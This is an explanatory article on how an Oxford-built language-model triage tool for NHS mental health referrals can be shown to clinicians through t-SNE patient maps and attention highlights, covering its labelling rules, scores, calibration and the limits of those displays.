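# Showing clinicians how a black-box triage model works: patient maps, highlighted evidence and their limits

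## What triage involves and why a model's stages might be shown

Triage means deciding, from the information available, which service a patient needs or how urgently they need it. In specialist mental health care in England, clinicians usually have to decide which team should take a referral, and they do this from written records before anyone on the team has assessed the patient. A triage model is a computer program that uses the same records to recommend a team. Some of these models compute in ways too complicated for a person to follow, but their builders can still show clinicians the main stages, using a map that places the patient among past patients and a copy of the patient's notes with the most heavily weighted passages shaded. Psychiatrists and computer scientists at Oxford and Liverpool proposed this approach and built a prototype for mental health referrals.

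### How a referral finds a team

Most patients of the National Health Service (NHS) start with a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor. If the GP thinks the patient needs specialist (secondary) care, the GP writes a referral that describes the patient's difficulties, symptoms and any risk of self-harm, suicide or harm to others. *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the referral usually goes to a community mental health team (CMHT), which often covers one geographical area and treats the whole range of mental illness. Smaller teams treat particular conditions, such as eating disorders or a first episode of psychosis (in which a person may hear voices or hold unshakeable false beliefs). A GP who suspects one of these conditions can write to the smaller team directly.

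The clinicians who receive the referral read it alongside any earlier diagnoses, treatments and hospital admissions in the patient's electronic health record. Most of this material is free text, written by doctors, nurses, social workers and psychologists for different purposes. An administrative note may be tens of words long, while a full assessment may be thousands. The team then accepts the patient for a clinical assessment, rejects the referral (for example, because it contains too little information or the patient does not seem to need secondary care), or sends it to a more suitable team.

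These services received between 370,000 and 470,000 new referrals in each month of 2023, according to the NHS figures that Taylor and colleagues quote. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance July 2026* (2026) reports 529,226 new referrals in July 2026 and 2.41 million people with an open referral at the end of that month. Some new referrals are for people the same provider already knows, so the monthly figure is not a count of new patients. Katharine Smith and colleagues cite a cost of £326 million for the initial assessments that followed new referrals in 2018–2019, in *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (2026).

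A referral may pass through several teams before one accepts it, which clinicians call "referral bouncing". Team A may forward a referral because it thinks Team B would suit the patient better, and Team B may then choose Team C or conclude that Team A should have kept the patient. Taylor and colleagues tabulated onward referrals within 30 days in the records of Oxford Health, the NHS trust that serves Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire. Patients referred first to the psychosis team had a 0.47 probability of onward referral to a general community mental health team and a 0.43 probability of onward referral to a crisis team. They suggest that the first figure may reflect unsuitable referrals, and that the second may arise because many people in crisis show features that resemble psychosis. Teams for older adults kept most of their referrals.

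Some bouncing is sound practice, since a CMHT that receives a patient in crisis ought to pass that patient to the crisis team. But the record seldom shows whether a team had a good clinical reason, the referral went to the wrong area, or the team applied its criteria to suit itself. A model trained on such records can therefore learn which teams accepted which patients, but mostly not why.

Critics call the patients who wait while teams settle the question a hidden waiting list. Some deteriorate and turn to emergency services. Smith and colleagues point to people whose first treatments have not relieved their depression. Their GP has little more to offer, but secondary services under pressure tend to accept only those at the highest immediate risk, so these patients can go through repeated referrals. The recorded waiting list is also long. NHS England Digital's *Mental Health, Learning Disability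 and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*, published in September 2026, counts 1,415,045 people waiting at the end of July, in a wide sector that includes talking therapies and dementia assessment.

Taylor and colleagues explicitly propose to assist triage, not automate it. Their model would find the relevant passages in a long record, suggest a team and help clinicians justify their decision. It is uncertain how much this would shorten waits. *Time to act*, a November 2026 report from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, argues that extra resources risk disappearing into the "same cycle of assessment, referral and return" unless services change how they organise care. The same objection applies to software. A program that reads notes quickly cannot make a reluctant team take a patient, though it could give two teams that disagree the same passages to discuss.

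### What the model computes

The Oxford model converts text into numbers and uses them to produce a recommendation. First, a language model called an encoder takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a list of numbers for each one. The list for a word depends on the words around it, so "low" gets different lists in "low mood" and "low risk". The model then combines these lists into an embedding, a single list of 768 numbers that represents the text. Attention weights determine how much each piece of text contributes to the embedding. Finally, a classifier uses the embedding to calculate a probability for each team.

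An invented note of three phrases illustrates the arithmetic. Each phrase counts as a single piece, and each list has two numbers instead of 768.

| Phrase | Numbers from the encoder | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| hears voices at night | (4, 0) | 0.7 |
| forgets appointments | (1, 2) | 0.2 |
| letter sent to GP | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Multiplying each list by its weight and adding the results gives the embedding (3.0, 0.5). If the classifier scores the psychosis team by the first number and the older adults' team by twice the second, the scores are 3.0 and 1.0. The usual conversion (raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing by the total) turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the model recommends the psychosis team. A display can plot the embedding as a point beside those of earlier patients, and use the weights to set how darkly each phrase is shaded. The real model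 keeps a separate set of weights for every team. This is known as label-wise attention, which Taylor and colleagues call "label-aware".

Anyone can check the toy case by hand, but nobody can follow the real encoder's calculation step by step. The encoder has about 125 million numbers that are set during training. Each input, called an instance, is the time-ordered notes from one referral of one patient, and half of the instances in the Oxford data are longer than 1,323 tokens. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, call a model a black box when the computation between input and output is too complex to yield a plain description of why the model gave that output.

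Developers of medical software have long considered whether clinicians could follow its reasoning. Joyce and colleagues describe MYCIN, an early medical expert system whose designers preferred decision trees because they thought physicians would accept only a system that could explain its conclusions. The developers of DIAGNO-II, a psychiatric program of the same era, compared decision trees with two statistical methods, found no clear difference in performance, and chose decision trees because these resembled the way clinicians reason.

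Patients have also raised this question. In September 2024, Smith and colleagues held a focus group about a triage tool from the same research programme, with 16 people who had used mental health services or cared for someone who had. One participant wanted to know "what factors the tool had taken into account", and worried that the clinician might not know either. The group favoured the tool overall, but it was small, and its members were paid co-researchers whom the organisers recruited from groups already attached to the programme and a partner centre. It is therefore better evidence of what patients may ask than of how many would ask it.

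### Transparency and three routes to interpretability

Joyce and colleagues wrote their framework because they found that researchers used "explainable" to mean many different things. They searched for papers on explainable AI in mental health published between January 2018 and April 2022 and found 25, of which 15 reported original research. Most of these 15 gave no definition of their own or only a partial one. In brain imaging especially, researchers tended to name a technique instead of defining the term. Only three of the eight imaging studies evaluated how people might use the explanations, and only partially.

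The paper uses "understandable" instead of "explainable", and a model is understandable if it is both transparent and interpretable. The purpose is trust, defined as staff being able to rely on a tool enough to spend less effort checking it. However, a clinician who checks less will also catch fewer of the model's errors. The paper writes a model as *g*(*f*(**x**)), where *f* turns the input **x** into features and *g* turns the features into an output such as a diagnosis or a recommended team. In the Oxford model, *f* turns notes into an embedding and *g* turns the embedding into team probabilities.

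Transparency concerns a model's inputs, **x**, and the features it derives from them, *f*(**x**). A model is transparent if its inputs and features correspond closely to how people understand those inputs, or if the relationships among inputs that the features represent have a clinical meaning. Joyce and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes a patient's age and score on a cognitive test. In the simplest case, the features are the inputs themselves, so *f*(**x**) = **x**. *f* may also be a formula that someone can write down, such as age plus the square of the test score. If *f* is too complicated to write down, the builders must show why it places two patients close together or far apart. For example, a young person and an old person with equally low scores may belong to different clinical groups, because the young one may have a cognitive disorder of unusually early onset. If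 *f* separates them, a clinician should be able to see that it does and recognise the reason. The framework does not specify whether "close" means a distance, a probability of belonging to the same group, or membership of the same set of nearest neighbours.

Interpretability concerns *g*, and a model needs only one of three things to qualify:

1. Someone can describe the computation, so that a reader understands the output as a transformation of the inputs.
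2. Someone can read the parameters, the numbers that training has set, and give them a clinical meaning.
3. The presentation of *g* lets a user explore, at least qualitatively, how outputs vary with inputs.

Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, meets all three. It first computes a weighted sum of the inputs, *f*(**x**) = **x**ᵀ**β**, where **β** is the list of weights. It then converts the sum into a probability with *g*(*f*(**x**)) = 1/(1 + exp(−*f*(**x**))).

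Suppose a model for psychosis starts from −2, adds 2 if the patient has abnormal beliefs and adds 1 if the patient has withdrawn from other people. (The numbers are invented.) A patient with both signs gets a sum of 1, which converts to a probability of 0.73. This computation is simple enough to describe in a sentence. The parameters are also easy to interpret. The sum is the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 2 means that abnormal beliefs multiply the odds of psychosis by *e*², about 7.4, whatever else is true of the patient. The model can report its result as a probability or as a natural frequency, "73 in 100 patients like this one", a format that Joyce and colleagues think may fit clinicians' reasoning better. If a user removes the abnormal beliefs, the figure falls to 27 in 100.

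### Why complex models end up with presentation

The first two routes are mostly unavailable for a deep neural network. Joyce and colleagues expect that builders can describe the computation only in the simplest cases, and that parameters have a clinical meaning only where a theory, such as that of linear statistics, supplies one. No one can say what any one of 125 million weights means for a patient. Joyce and colleagues expect many applications to rely on presentation instead.

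Joyce and colleagues test the framework on a study that used brain scans to identify people likely to have obsessive compulsive disorder. Two of the study's three designs passed the scans through layers of a neural network and, as published, were neither transparent nor interpretable. The third design first gave each brain region a value proportional to its probability of being abnormal. Clinicians can understand this value, so Joyce and colleagues count the design as transparent. They also judge that its published results meet the presentation criterion.

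Joyce and colleagues argue that the way a model is presented should match how clinicians think about the task. Diagnosis mostly runs from evidence to hypothesis. The clinician observes abnormal beliefs, for example, and asks which condition best accounts for them, a form of inference called abduction. The plausibility of a diagnosis *D* given signs *S* is proportional to Pr(*S*|*D*) × Pr(*D*), where Pr(*S*|*D*) is how often the diagnosis produces those signs and Pr(*D*) is how common the diagnosis is. Triage is similar, with teams in place of diagnoses. Joyce and colleagues imagine interactive displays in which a clinician adds or removes a symptom and sees how the probability changes. They compare these to nomograms, printed charts from which a user can read off the result of a complicated formula without knowing the formula.

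This is the most permissive part of the framework. Because one route is enough, a model can count as interpretable by its display alone, and the definition does not require the display to match the computation behind it. However, Joyce and colleagues advise builders who need an opaque *f* to pair it with a readable *g* rather than make everything opaque.

Taylor and colleagues, with Joyce as senior author, applied the idea to triage and called it "interpretability through presentation". They argue that the inner mechanism of a system built on a language model may never be explainable, but that its builders can still show the key stages between input and output as "graphical intuitions". Their model has two such stages. It first maps an instance to a location among the 768-number embeddings, then maps that location to the probability that each of five specialist teams would accept the patient.

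The first display, a patient map, plots the embeddings of past instances in two dimensions, shows which team took each one, and marks the new patient with a red cross. It is meant to show clinicians how "prototypical" the patient is of the recommended team. A cross deep inside the psychosis team's cluster would suggest a typical case, while one between two clusters would suggest a doubtful case. The second display shades the patient's notes according to the attention weights. It is meant to help clinicians find the text that drives the recommendation, so that they can quickly reach the evidence they need to justify a decision to colleagues.

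Taylor and colleagues published both promises as proposals. They demonstrated the displays on four short fictional examples written by one of the authors, a clinician, and left a trial with working clinicians to later research. The displays also do less than the interactive tools of the 2023 framework. A map and a shaded note show what the model did with one record, so a clinician who wants to know what would change the recommendation has to alter the record and run the model again. This limit matters most for the highlights. Saying that a passage drives a recommendation means that the recommendation would change, or at least weaken, without it, but an attention weight on its own records only how much the passage counted in a sum.

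## Choosing which stages to show

Builders have to decide what counts as a stage before they can draw the stages of a triage model. Taylor and colleagues name only two, but the Oxford system has about nine steps between the trust's records and the recommendation. The displays leave out several steps that can change which team a patient gets.

### From the trust's records to training examples

The researchers had about 8 million de-identified notes on roughly 200,000 Oxford Health patients, written over more than a decade. They used referral and discharge dates to divide the notes into instances. They kept all of a patient's instances in either the training or the evaluation data, because a model tested on patients whose notes it had trained on could score well just by recognising them.

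Each instance also needed a label naming the team that accepted the patient. The trust's system has a field for this, but staff fill it in unreliably, so the researchers worked out a rule with local clinicians. Taylor (2024), the preprint's first author, states it most clearly in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Large Language Models for the NHS and Psychiatry*. A referral counts as rejected if the team closed it within 14 days and as accepted if it was still open after that.

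The rule let the researchers label thousands of referrals without asking clinicians to read them, but it uses how long a referral stayed open as a proxy for acceptance. If a team takes three weeks to turn a patient away, the rule counts that patient as accepted. Many referrals closed on the day they arrived, and the rule probably labels most of those correctly. But closures also have a small peak at around 14 days, so moving the cut-off by a few days could relabel a whole group of referrals.

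The researchers then kept only the referrals that one of five specialist teams had accepted. These teams treat eating disorders, people with intellectual disabilities, older adults (including those with dementia), early psychosis, and mental illness around pregnancy and birth (perinatal psychiatry). This left 17,629 instances for training and 4,272 for evaluation. The researchers excluded crisis teams, whose referrals depend on urgency, and general CMHTs, some of which both treat patients and sort referrals for other teams. When the researchers included CMHTs, the model assigned them patients whom specialist teams had accepted.

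The preprint and Taylor's thesis differ on which notes an instance contains. According to the preprint, an instance runs from the referral through the following episode of care, up to discharge. According to the thesis, it contains only notes written on or before the referral date, so that the model never trains on text written after a clinician's decision. The difference matters because notes written after acceptance would include entries by the accepting team's own staff, and a model could find the right answer by picking up the team's name. Both report the same numbers of instances and the same scores, so they seem to describe the same experiment, in which case they can't both be right.

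The journal version, *Model development for bespoke large language models for digital triage assistance* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024), has almost the same abstract as the preprint and adds a link to public code. The researchers keep the trained models private because language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and these were trained on patients' notes. Outsiders can study the method but can't rerun the original model. Anyone who reuses the design should check in the data-preparation code that every note predates the decision. Until someone does, the scores below may be too high.

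### Fitting a long record into the encoder

The encoder is an adapted version of RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from 2019. To fit it to the vocabulary of local clinicians, the researchers continued its training on Oxford Health notes by hiding words and having the model predict them. RoBERTa compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. It takes at most 512 tokens at a time, and most records are far longer. A quarter of the instances exceed 3,658 tokens, and the longest have about 50,000.

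Taylor and colleagues compared three ways of handling long records. All three start with the newest note, which clinicians also usually see at the top of their screens.

- **Voting** (the paper's "brute force" method) classifies each note separately and recommends the team with the most votes. A two-line note about a phone call counts as much as a full assessment.
- **Truncation** joins the notes together and keeps only the first 512 tokens. A variant uses Clinical Longformer, a model built for longer texts, and keeps 4,096.
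- **Segmenting** ("segment-and-batch") joins the notes and cuts them into pieces of 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The encoder processes each piece separately, and the program puts the results back in their original order. Label-wise attention then weights every token in the record for each team, and a classifier turns the weighted summaries into five probabilities.

The table gives the results, together with Taylor's estimate of how much of an average record each method throws away.

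| Method | Tokens lost | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 1.8% | 0.935 | 0.846 |
| Truncation at 512 tokens | 50.5% | 0.974 | 0.922 |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 12.7% | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| Segmenting | 5.2% | 0.981 | 0.938 |

Segmenting did best, and it also produces weights for all the text it processes, which the highlights need. But truncation at 512 tokens, which discards half of an average record, makes only about 30 more errors than segmenting in 4,272 instances. Most of the information about the right team must therefore be in the newest notes (or, if the preprint describes the instances correctly, in notes written after a team had accepted the patient). Voting keeps nearly all the text and does worst, so keeping more text does not help much if the method combines it badly.

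The extra training on local notes mattered most when the model had little text. Without it, the F1 score for truncation at 512 tokens fell from 0.922 to 0.772, while the score for segmenting fell only from 0.938 to 0.922. All three methods did better on longer instances, so the average scores probably overstate how well the model would do for patients who are new to the service, whose records may contain little more than the GP's letter.

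### What the two scores measure

Accuracy is the share of recommendations that match the label. F1 combines precision and recall, which are calculated separately for each team. Precision is the share of patients recommended to a team whom that team had accepted. Recall is the share of a team's accepted patients whom the model recommended to it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

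The two scores differ because the teams differ in size. Older adults' teams supplied far more instances than the others, and the researchers kept this imbalance because they wanted a tool for services as they are. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 referrals belong to the older adults' team and 100 to the perinatal team. The model gets 895 of the 900 right but only 80 of the 100. Its accuracy is 0.975. The F1 scores are 0.99 for the older adults' team and 0.86 for the perinatal team, and their average is 0.93. The accuracy is high even though the model would send a fifth of the perinatal patients to the wrong team.

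Taylor and colleagues don't say how they averaged across teams, but the average must give small teams more weight than their size alone would. The best model's recall is 0.933, while an average weighted by team size would equal its accuracy, 0.981. If each team counts equally and the older adults' team had perfect recall, the other four would average about 0.92, and one of them could be well below that. The preprint gives no scores for individual teams, so a perinatal clinician can't tell how often the model would miss their patients.

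Both scores also measure agreement with the 14-day rule. The researchers had no sample of referrals that experts had judged independently, so an accuracy of 0.981 means that the model usually predicts the team that kept the referral open, which may not have been the best team for the patient.

### What the prototype leaves out

The prototype's two panels show only some of the nine stages.

| Stage | In the prototype |
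|---|---|
| 1. Label past referrals with the 14-day rule | Hidden |
| 2. Keep only referrals that one of the five teams accepted | Hidden |
| 3. Gather the patient's notes, newest first | Shown, as text |
| 4. Drop everything after about 12,000 tokens | Hidden |
| 5. Cut the remaining text into segments | Hidden |
| 6. Encode each segment | Hidden |
| 7. Weight the tokens for each team | Shown, as highlights |
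| 8. Summarise the record as an embedding | Shown, as a point on the map |
| 9. Calculate five probabilities and pick the highest | Probabilities hidden |

The displayed stages can reveal some errors. Taylor found that the model gave some weight to addresses, clinicians' names and the names of buildings that contained words such as "memory". A model can recommend the right team this way, because older adults are often assessed at the same few sites, but the recommendation would then depend on where the patient had been and might fail if a clinic moved. A clinician who sees an address shaded dark blue has good reason to distrust the recommendation.

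Errors in the labels are much harder to spot. Suppose an eating disorders team used to refuse patients over 60, and the older adults' team took them instead. The model would learn to send a 65-year-old with anorexia to the older adults' team. The map would show her as a typical case, among similar patients whom that team had accepted, and the displays would make the service's old practice look like a clinical reason for the referral.

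Some of these habits may disadvantage particular groups. Taylor could not check for this without data on patients' age, sex, ethnicity or socio-economic status. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) report "persistent intersectional biases" in language models applied to another kind of triage, in emergency departments. These biases depend on combinations of characteristics such as sex and ethnicity.

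The restriction to accepted referrals means the model cannot output "none of these". Its five probabilities always add up to 1, so a patient who suits none of the five teams still gets a recommendation, along with highlights and a cross on the map. Taylor and colleagues left out a "reject" option on purpose. They feared the model would "default to rejection" and repeat the arbitrary refusals that critics blame on the present system. Many patients already go from team to team, so this worry is reasonable.

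But the choice has a drawback for patients who belong with a general CMHT, which the model can't recommend either. The psychosis team has the highest probability of onward referral to a CMHT among the five teams (0.47), but the perinatal team (0.36) and the intellectual disability team (0.29) also pass on many patients. The psychosis team's other figure, 0.43 for crisis teams, is doubtful because the table in the thesis has no column for crisis teams and lists the 0.43 in the psychosis team's own column. It probably refers to patients who stayed there. If 30 of every 100 incoming referrals belonged with none of the five teams, the model would be wrong about all 30, and its accuracy could not exceed 70 per cent. The evaluation could not detect this problem because it also contained only accepted referrals.

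As one solution, Taylor and colleagues suggest training a separate accept-or-reject model for each team. All five could then decline a patient. They point out that each model would also learn its team's unfair refusals.

The limit of about 12,000 tokens affects fewer patients. Ninety per cent of instances have 11,427 tokens or fewer, so slightly under one in ten exceeds the limit. The newest notes come first, so the limit cuts off the oldest ones. This could matter for a patient whose early notes describe a psychotic episode, because the psychosis team is meant for people having their first episode. The display could make the error worse if it printed the whole record and shaded only the part the model had processed, because the old notes would look as though the model had given them little weight. A line across the record labelled "notes below this point not used" would prevent this. The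 limit depends on the graphics card's memory, so a trust with a different machine might get a different recommendation from the same record.

Cutting the text into segments can also distort its meaning. The encoder processes each segment separately, so the numbers for a word depend only on the words in that segment. If a cut splits "no evidence of psychosis", the encoder may process "psychosis" without the words that negate it. Builders can test for this by shifting all the cuts by 50 tokens and counting how many recommendations change.

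Label-wise attention produces five summaries of a record, one for each team, but the map shows a single point for each instance. Neither the preprint nor the thesis explains whether that point represents the summary for the recommended team, an average of all five or something else.

Another problem arises when a team refuses a patient whom the model recommended. If nobody adds to the record, the next team gives the model the same notes and, as Taylor points out, gets the same output. The refusing team's reason would help the next clinician, so the service should ask for it and show it beside the recommendation.

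### Showing the probabilities

Probabilities are the easiest hidden stage to add, since the model already calculates them. A display should show all five. If the psychosis team has a probability of 0.50 and the older adults' team has 0.45, a clinician should consider both, but a screen that shows only the most probable team would omit the second.

The numbers also need to be calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 recommendations made with a probability of 0.9 are correct. *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* (Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) argues that triage of CT scans requires calibrated predictions and evidence that points to a location in the scan. Referral triage has similar needs, except that the evidence would point to passages of text instead of regions of the body. The Oxford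 preprint reports nothing about calibration. High accuracy doesn't guarantee it, because a model that is right 98 per cent of the time could still give a probability of 0.99 to most of its mistakes.

To check calibration, builders take referrals that the model did not train on, group them by the probability of the recommended team, and compare the average probability in each group with the share of correct recommendations. Here is an invented example with 1,000 referrals:

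| Probability of recommended team | Referrals | Average probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

This model is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of referrals in each group, is about 0.05. This average is called the expected calibration error. A common remedy is to divide the classifier's scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In the three-phrase example from the previous section, a temperature of 2 would change the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The recommended team stays the same, but the recommendation looks less certain on the display. Builders choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on one set of referrals and then check it on another.

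Each team needs its own calibration check, because good results for the large older adults' team can hide poor results for a small one. These checks take a lot of data. The best Oxford model made only about 81 errors in its whole evaluation, so a small team might account for only a few of them.

On screen, "88% psychosis team" sounds like a statement about what the patient needs. It would be more accurate to use the natural frequencies that Joyce and colleagues favour: "Of 100 past referrals with this score that one of these five teams accepted, the psychosis team took 88." This is longer, but it makes clear that the figure is about past decisions and excludes everyone the five teams turned away. Calibration can't solve the "none of these" problem, because the probabilities match results only for patients like those in the calibration check. An unfamiliar patient may still get a probability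 of 0.95.

### Drawing up a stage list

Builders can draw up the list before they design any display. They should start with the source of the records and write down every operation that could change a recommendation, including those done only once, before training. For each operation, they should record its input, its output, what can go wrong and what a clinician could check. The table gives these details for the Oxford system.

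| Stage | Enters | Leaves | What can go wrong | What a clinician could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Referral and closing dates | "Accepted" or "rejected" | A slow refusal counts as acceptance | A sample of labels against the notes |
| Selection | All labelled referrals | Those accepted by five teams | Some patients suit none of the teams | Whether the right team is on the list |
| Gathering notes | The patient's record | Joined notes, newest first | Notes are missing, or postdate the decision in training | Dates of the first and last notes |
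| Length limit | Joined notes | About 12,000 tokens | Old history disappears | The line where the model stopped |
| Segmenting and encoding | Remaining text | A list of numbers for each token | A cut separates "no" from "psychosis" | Nothing directly; builders must test it |
| Weighting | Lists of numbers | Weights and a summary for each team | Weight falls on an address or a name | The highlighted text |
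| Embedding for the map | The summaries | One point | The point leaves out what separates two teams | The notes of nearby past patients, where the rules allow |
| Probabilities | The summaries | Five numbers | Overconfidence, especially for small teams | The calibration results for that team |

Builders should then find out which stages matter most by changing them one at a time and counting how many recommendations change. For example, they could move the 14-day cut-off to 10 or 21 days and retrain the model, or they could halve the length limit. If changing a stage affects hardly any recommendations, a line about it in the documentation may be enough.

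A stage's place on the screen depends on whether its effect varies from patient to patient. The labelling rule and the list of five teams are the same for everyone, so a permanent notice can explain them. The length limit and the probabilities affect each patient differently, so they belong beside that patient's notes. Clinicians have no practical way to check the encoder, so the builders have to test it and publish the results, broken down by team and by length of record.

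## Drawing a map of past patients and placing the new one

To draw a patient map, a program has to reduce the 768 numbers that represent each past referral to two coordinates. Taylor and colleagues used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which is designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it but mostly does not preserve longer distances. Some features of the map therefore reflect the method rather than the patients. Each point is an instance, meaning one referral of one patient, but this section calls it a "patient" for short.

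### How t-SNE works

The formulas below follow Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. *D*ᵢⱼ is the squared distance between patients *i* and *j* in the full space, which is the sum of the squared differences between their 768 numbers. For each patient *i*, the program first gives every other patient *j* a probability of being *i*'s neighbour:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*D*ᵢⱼ / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*D*ᵢₖ / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

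The sum covers every patient except *i*, so the probabilities add up to 1. A larger *σ*ᵢ makes them fall more slowly with distance. Suppose there are three other patients, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. If *σ*ᵢ² is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If *σ*ᵢ² is 4, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

The builder chooses a single number for the whole map, the perplexity, and the program finds the *σ*ᵢ that gives each patient that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) is the entropy of the patient's neighbour probabilities. It works like a count of effective neighbours, so a patient with five equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 5. The two sets of probabilities above have perplexities of 1.7 and 2.8. Builders often choose about 30. If a team has accepted fewer than 30 patients, then at a perplexity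 of 30 some of its patients' neighbours must come from other teams, and the team may not form a cluster.

The program then combines the two probabilities for each pair, where *n* is the number of patients:

*P*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

It also needs probabilities for positions on the page. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the squared distance between two points on the map, then:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *E*ᵢⱼ)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *E*ₖₗ)⁻¹, summed over all pairs *k*, *l*

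This function has a "heavy tail", meaning it falls slowly with distance. At a squared distance of 9, 1/(1 + 9) is 0.1, whereas exp(−9) is about 0.0001. The heavy tail lets the points for moderately similar patients lie well apart, so thousands of points don't crowd into the middle of the page. It also opens up gaps between clusters.

Finally, the program moves the points around to make *Q* match *P* as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

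KL = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ ln(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. A pair with *P* = 0.1 and *Q* = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the sum, while a pair with *P* = 0.01 and *Q* = 0.1 subtracts 0.02. The divergence therefore penalises drawing similar patients far apart much more than drawing dissimilar patients close together. The program starts from a rough layout and moves the points in small steps until the divergence stops falling. It can stop at many different layouts, so two runs on the same patients may produce different maps.

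### What a clinician can read from the map

Two patients who are close together on the map are probably close in the full space too, but some will be dissimilar, because the program has to place every patient somewhere.

Distances between clusters are much less informative. If the psychosis cluster is next to the perinatal cluster and far from the older adults' cluster, psychosis patients don't necessarily resemble perinatal patients more than older adults. *P*ᵢⱼ is close to zero for patients in different clusters, whether they are fairly different or extremely different, so the degree of difference has little effect on how the program arranges the clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes reading these distances as similarity as a common mistake among inexperienced users. Its review of 71 papers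 from biology, chemistry, physics and business found that misinterpretation was common there too. If published scientists misread such plots, clinicians sorting referrals probably will as well.

The size and density of a cluster can also mislead, because *σ*ᵢ adapts to each patient's surroundings. If one team's patients are nearly identical and another's vary widely, *σ*ᵢ will be smaller for the first team, and the two clusters may look equally compact.

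A more serious problem for triage is that the map may hide doubt about patients who fit two teams. It would be most useful if it drew them between the two clusters. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped the genetic data of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They warn that t-SNE and UMAP, a related method, may draw a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster rather than between two. An older patient with an intellectual disability could likewise appear deep inside the older adults' cluster, although the intellectual disability team would also be a good fit. A cross in the middle of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that the patient is a typical case.

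### The map and the recommendation

The classifier calculates the team probabilities from the full summaries of the record. A separate program draws the two-dimensional map, and the position of the red cross doesn't affect the recommendation. The cross can therefore land in the older adults' cluster when the model recommends the psychosis team. That might mean that the case is borderline, or only that the drawing is poor, and clinicians can't tell which from the map alone.

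The clusters are partly a product of training. The Oxford researchers trained the encoder and the classifier together to predict which team had accepted each patient, and this favours embeddings that separate the five teams' patients. Clean clusters therefore show that training succeeded, but not that the five groups of patients are naturally distinct or that the teams divided them sensibly.

Builders can test this by shuffling the labels, retraining the model and mapping the training patients again. A network this large may memorise many of the meaningless labels, and the new map would then show clusters too. It also helps to map the language model's embeddings before any triage training. If each team's patients already cluster separately on that map, the notes must differ, but the difference could be in staff vocabulary or clinic addresses rather than the patients' conditions.

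### What t-SNE can hide

Researchers had already proved that t-SNE shows clusters if the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues proved that clusters on the map don't imply strong clusters in the data.

The silhouette score measures the strength of the clusters. For each patient, *a* is the average distance to the other patients in the same cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the patients in the nearest other cluster. The patient's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the overall score is the average across all patients. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they barely differ.

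Suppose there are two clusters, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes these to 100 and 108.

| | Original | After adding 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 100 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 108 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.39 |
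| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In the original data, patients in the other cluster are three times as far away as patients in the same cluster. After the change they are only 4 per cent further away, but t-SNE's optimal layouts are exactly the same. Adding 99 to every *D*ᵢⱼ multiplies each exponential in the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*) by exp(−99/2*σ*ᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The neighbour probabilities don't change, and neither does anything the program calculates from them.

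Bergam and colleagues prove this in general. For almost any clustered dataset, there is an "impostor" dataset with the same t-SNE layouts at every perplexity but a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 could come from data with a score close to 0. They built an impostor for a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was hard to tell apart from the original's.

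The theorem shows that the Oxford map can't be used to measure how strongly the patients cluster, though it doesn't prove that this map has an exact impostor. An exact impostor for *n* patients may need as many as *n* − 1 dimensions, and the Oxford model has only 768 for its 17,629 training patients. To measure clustering, builders can easily calculate the silhouette score from the embeddings themselves.

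Nearly identical data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far from one another and changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent. Different changes produced strikingly different maps. This matters for real data because distances between points with many dimensions tend to be similar.

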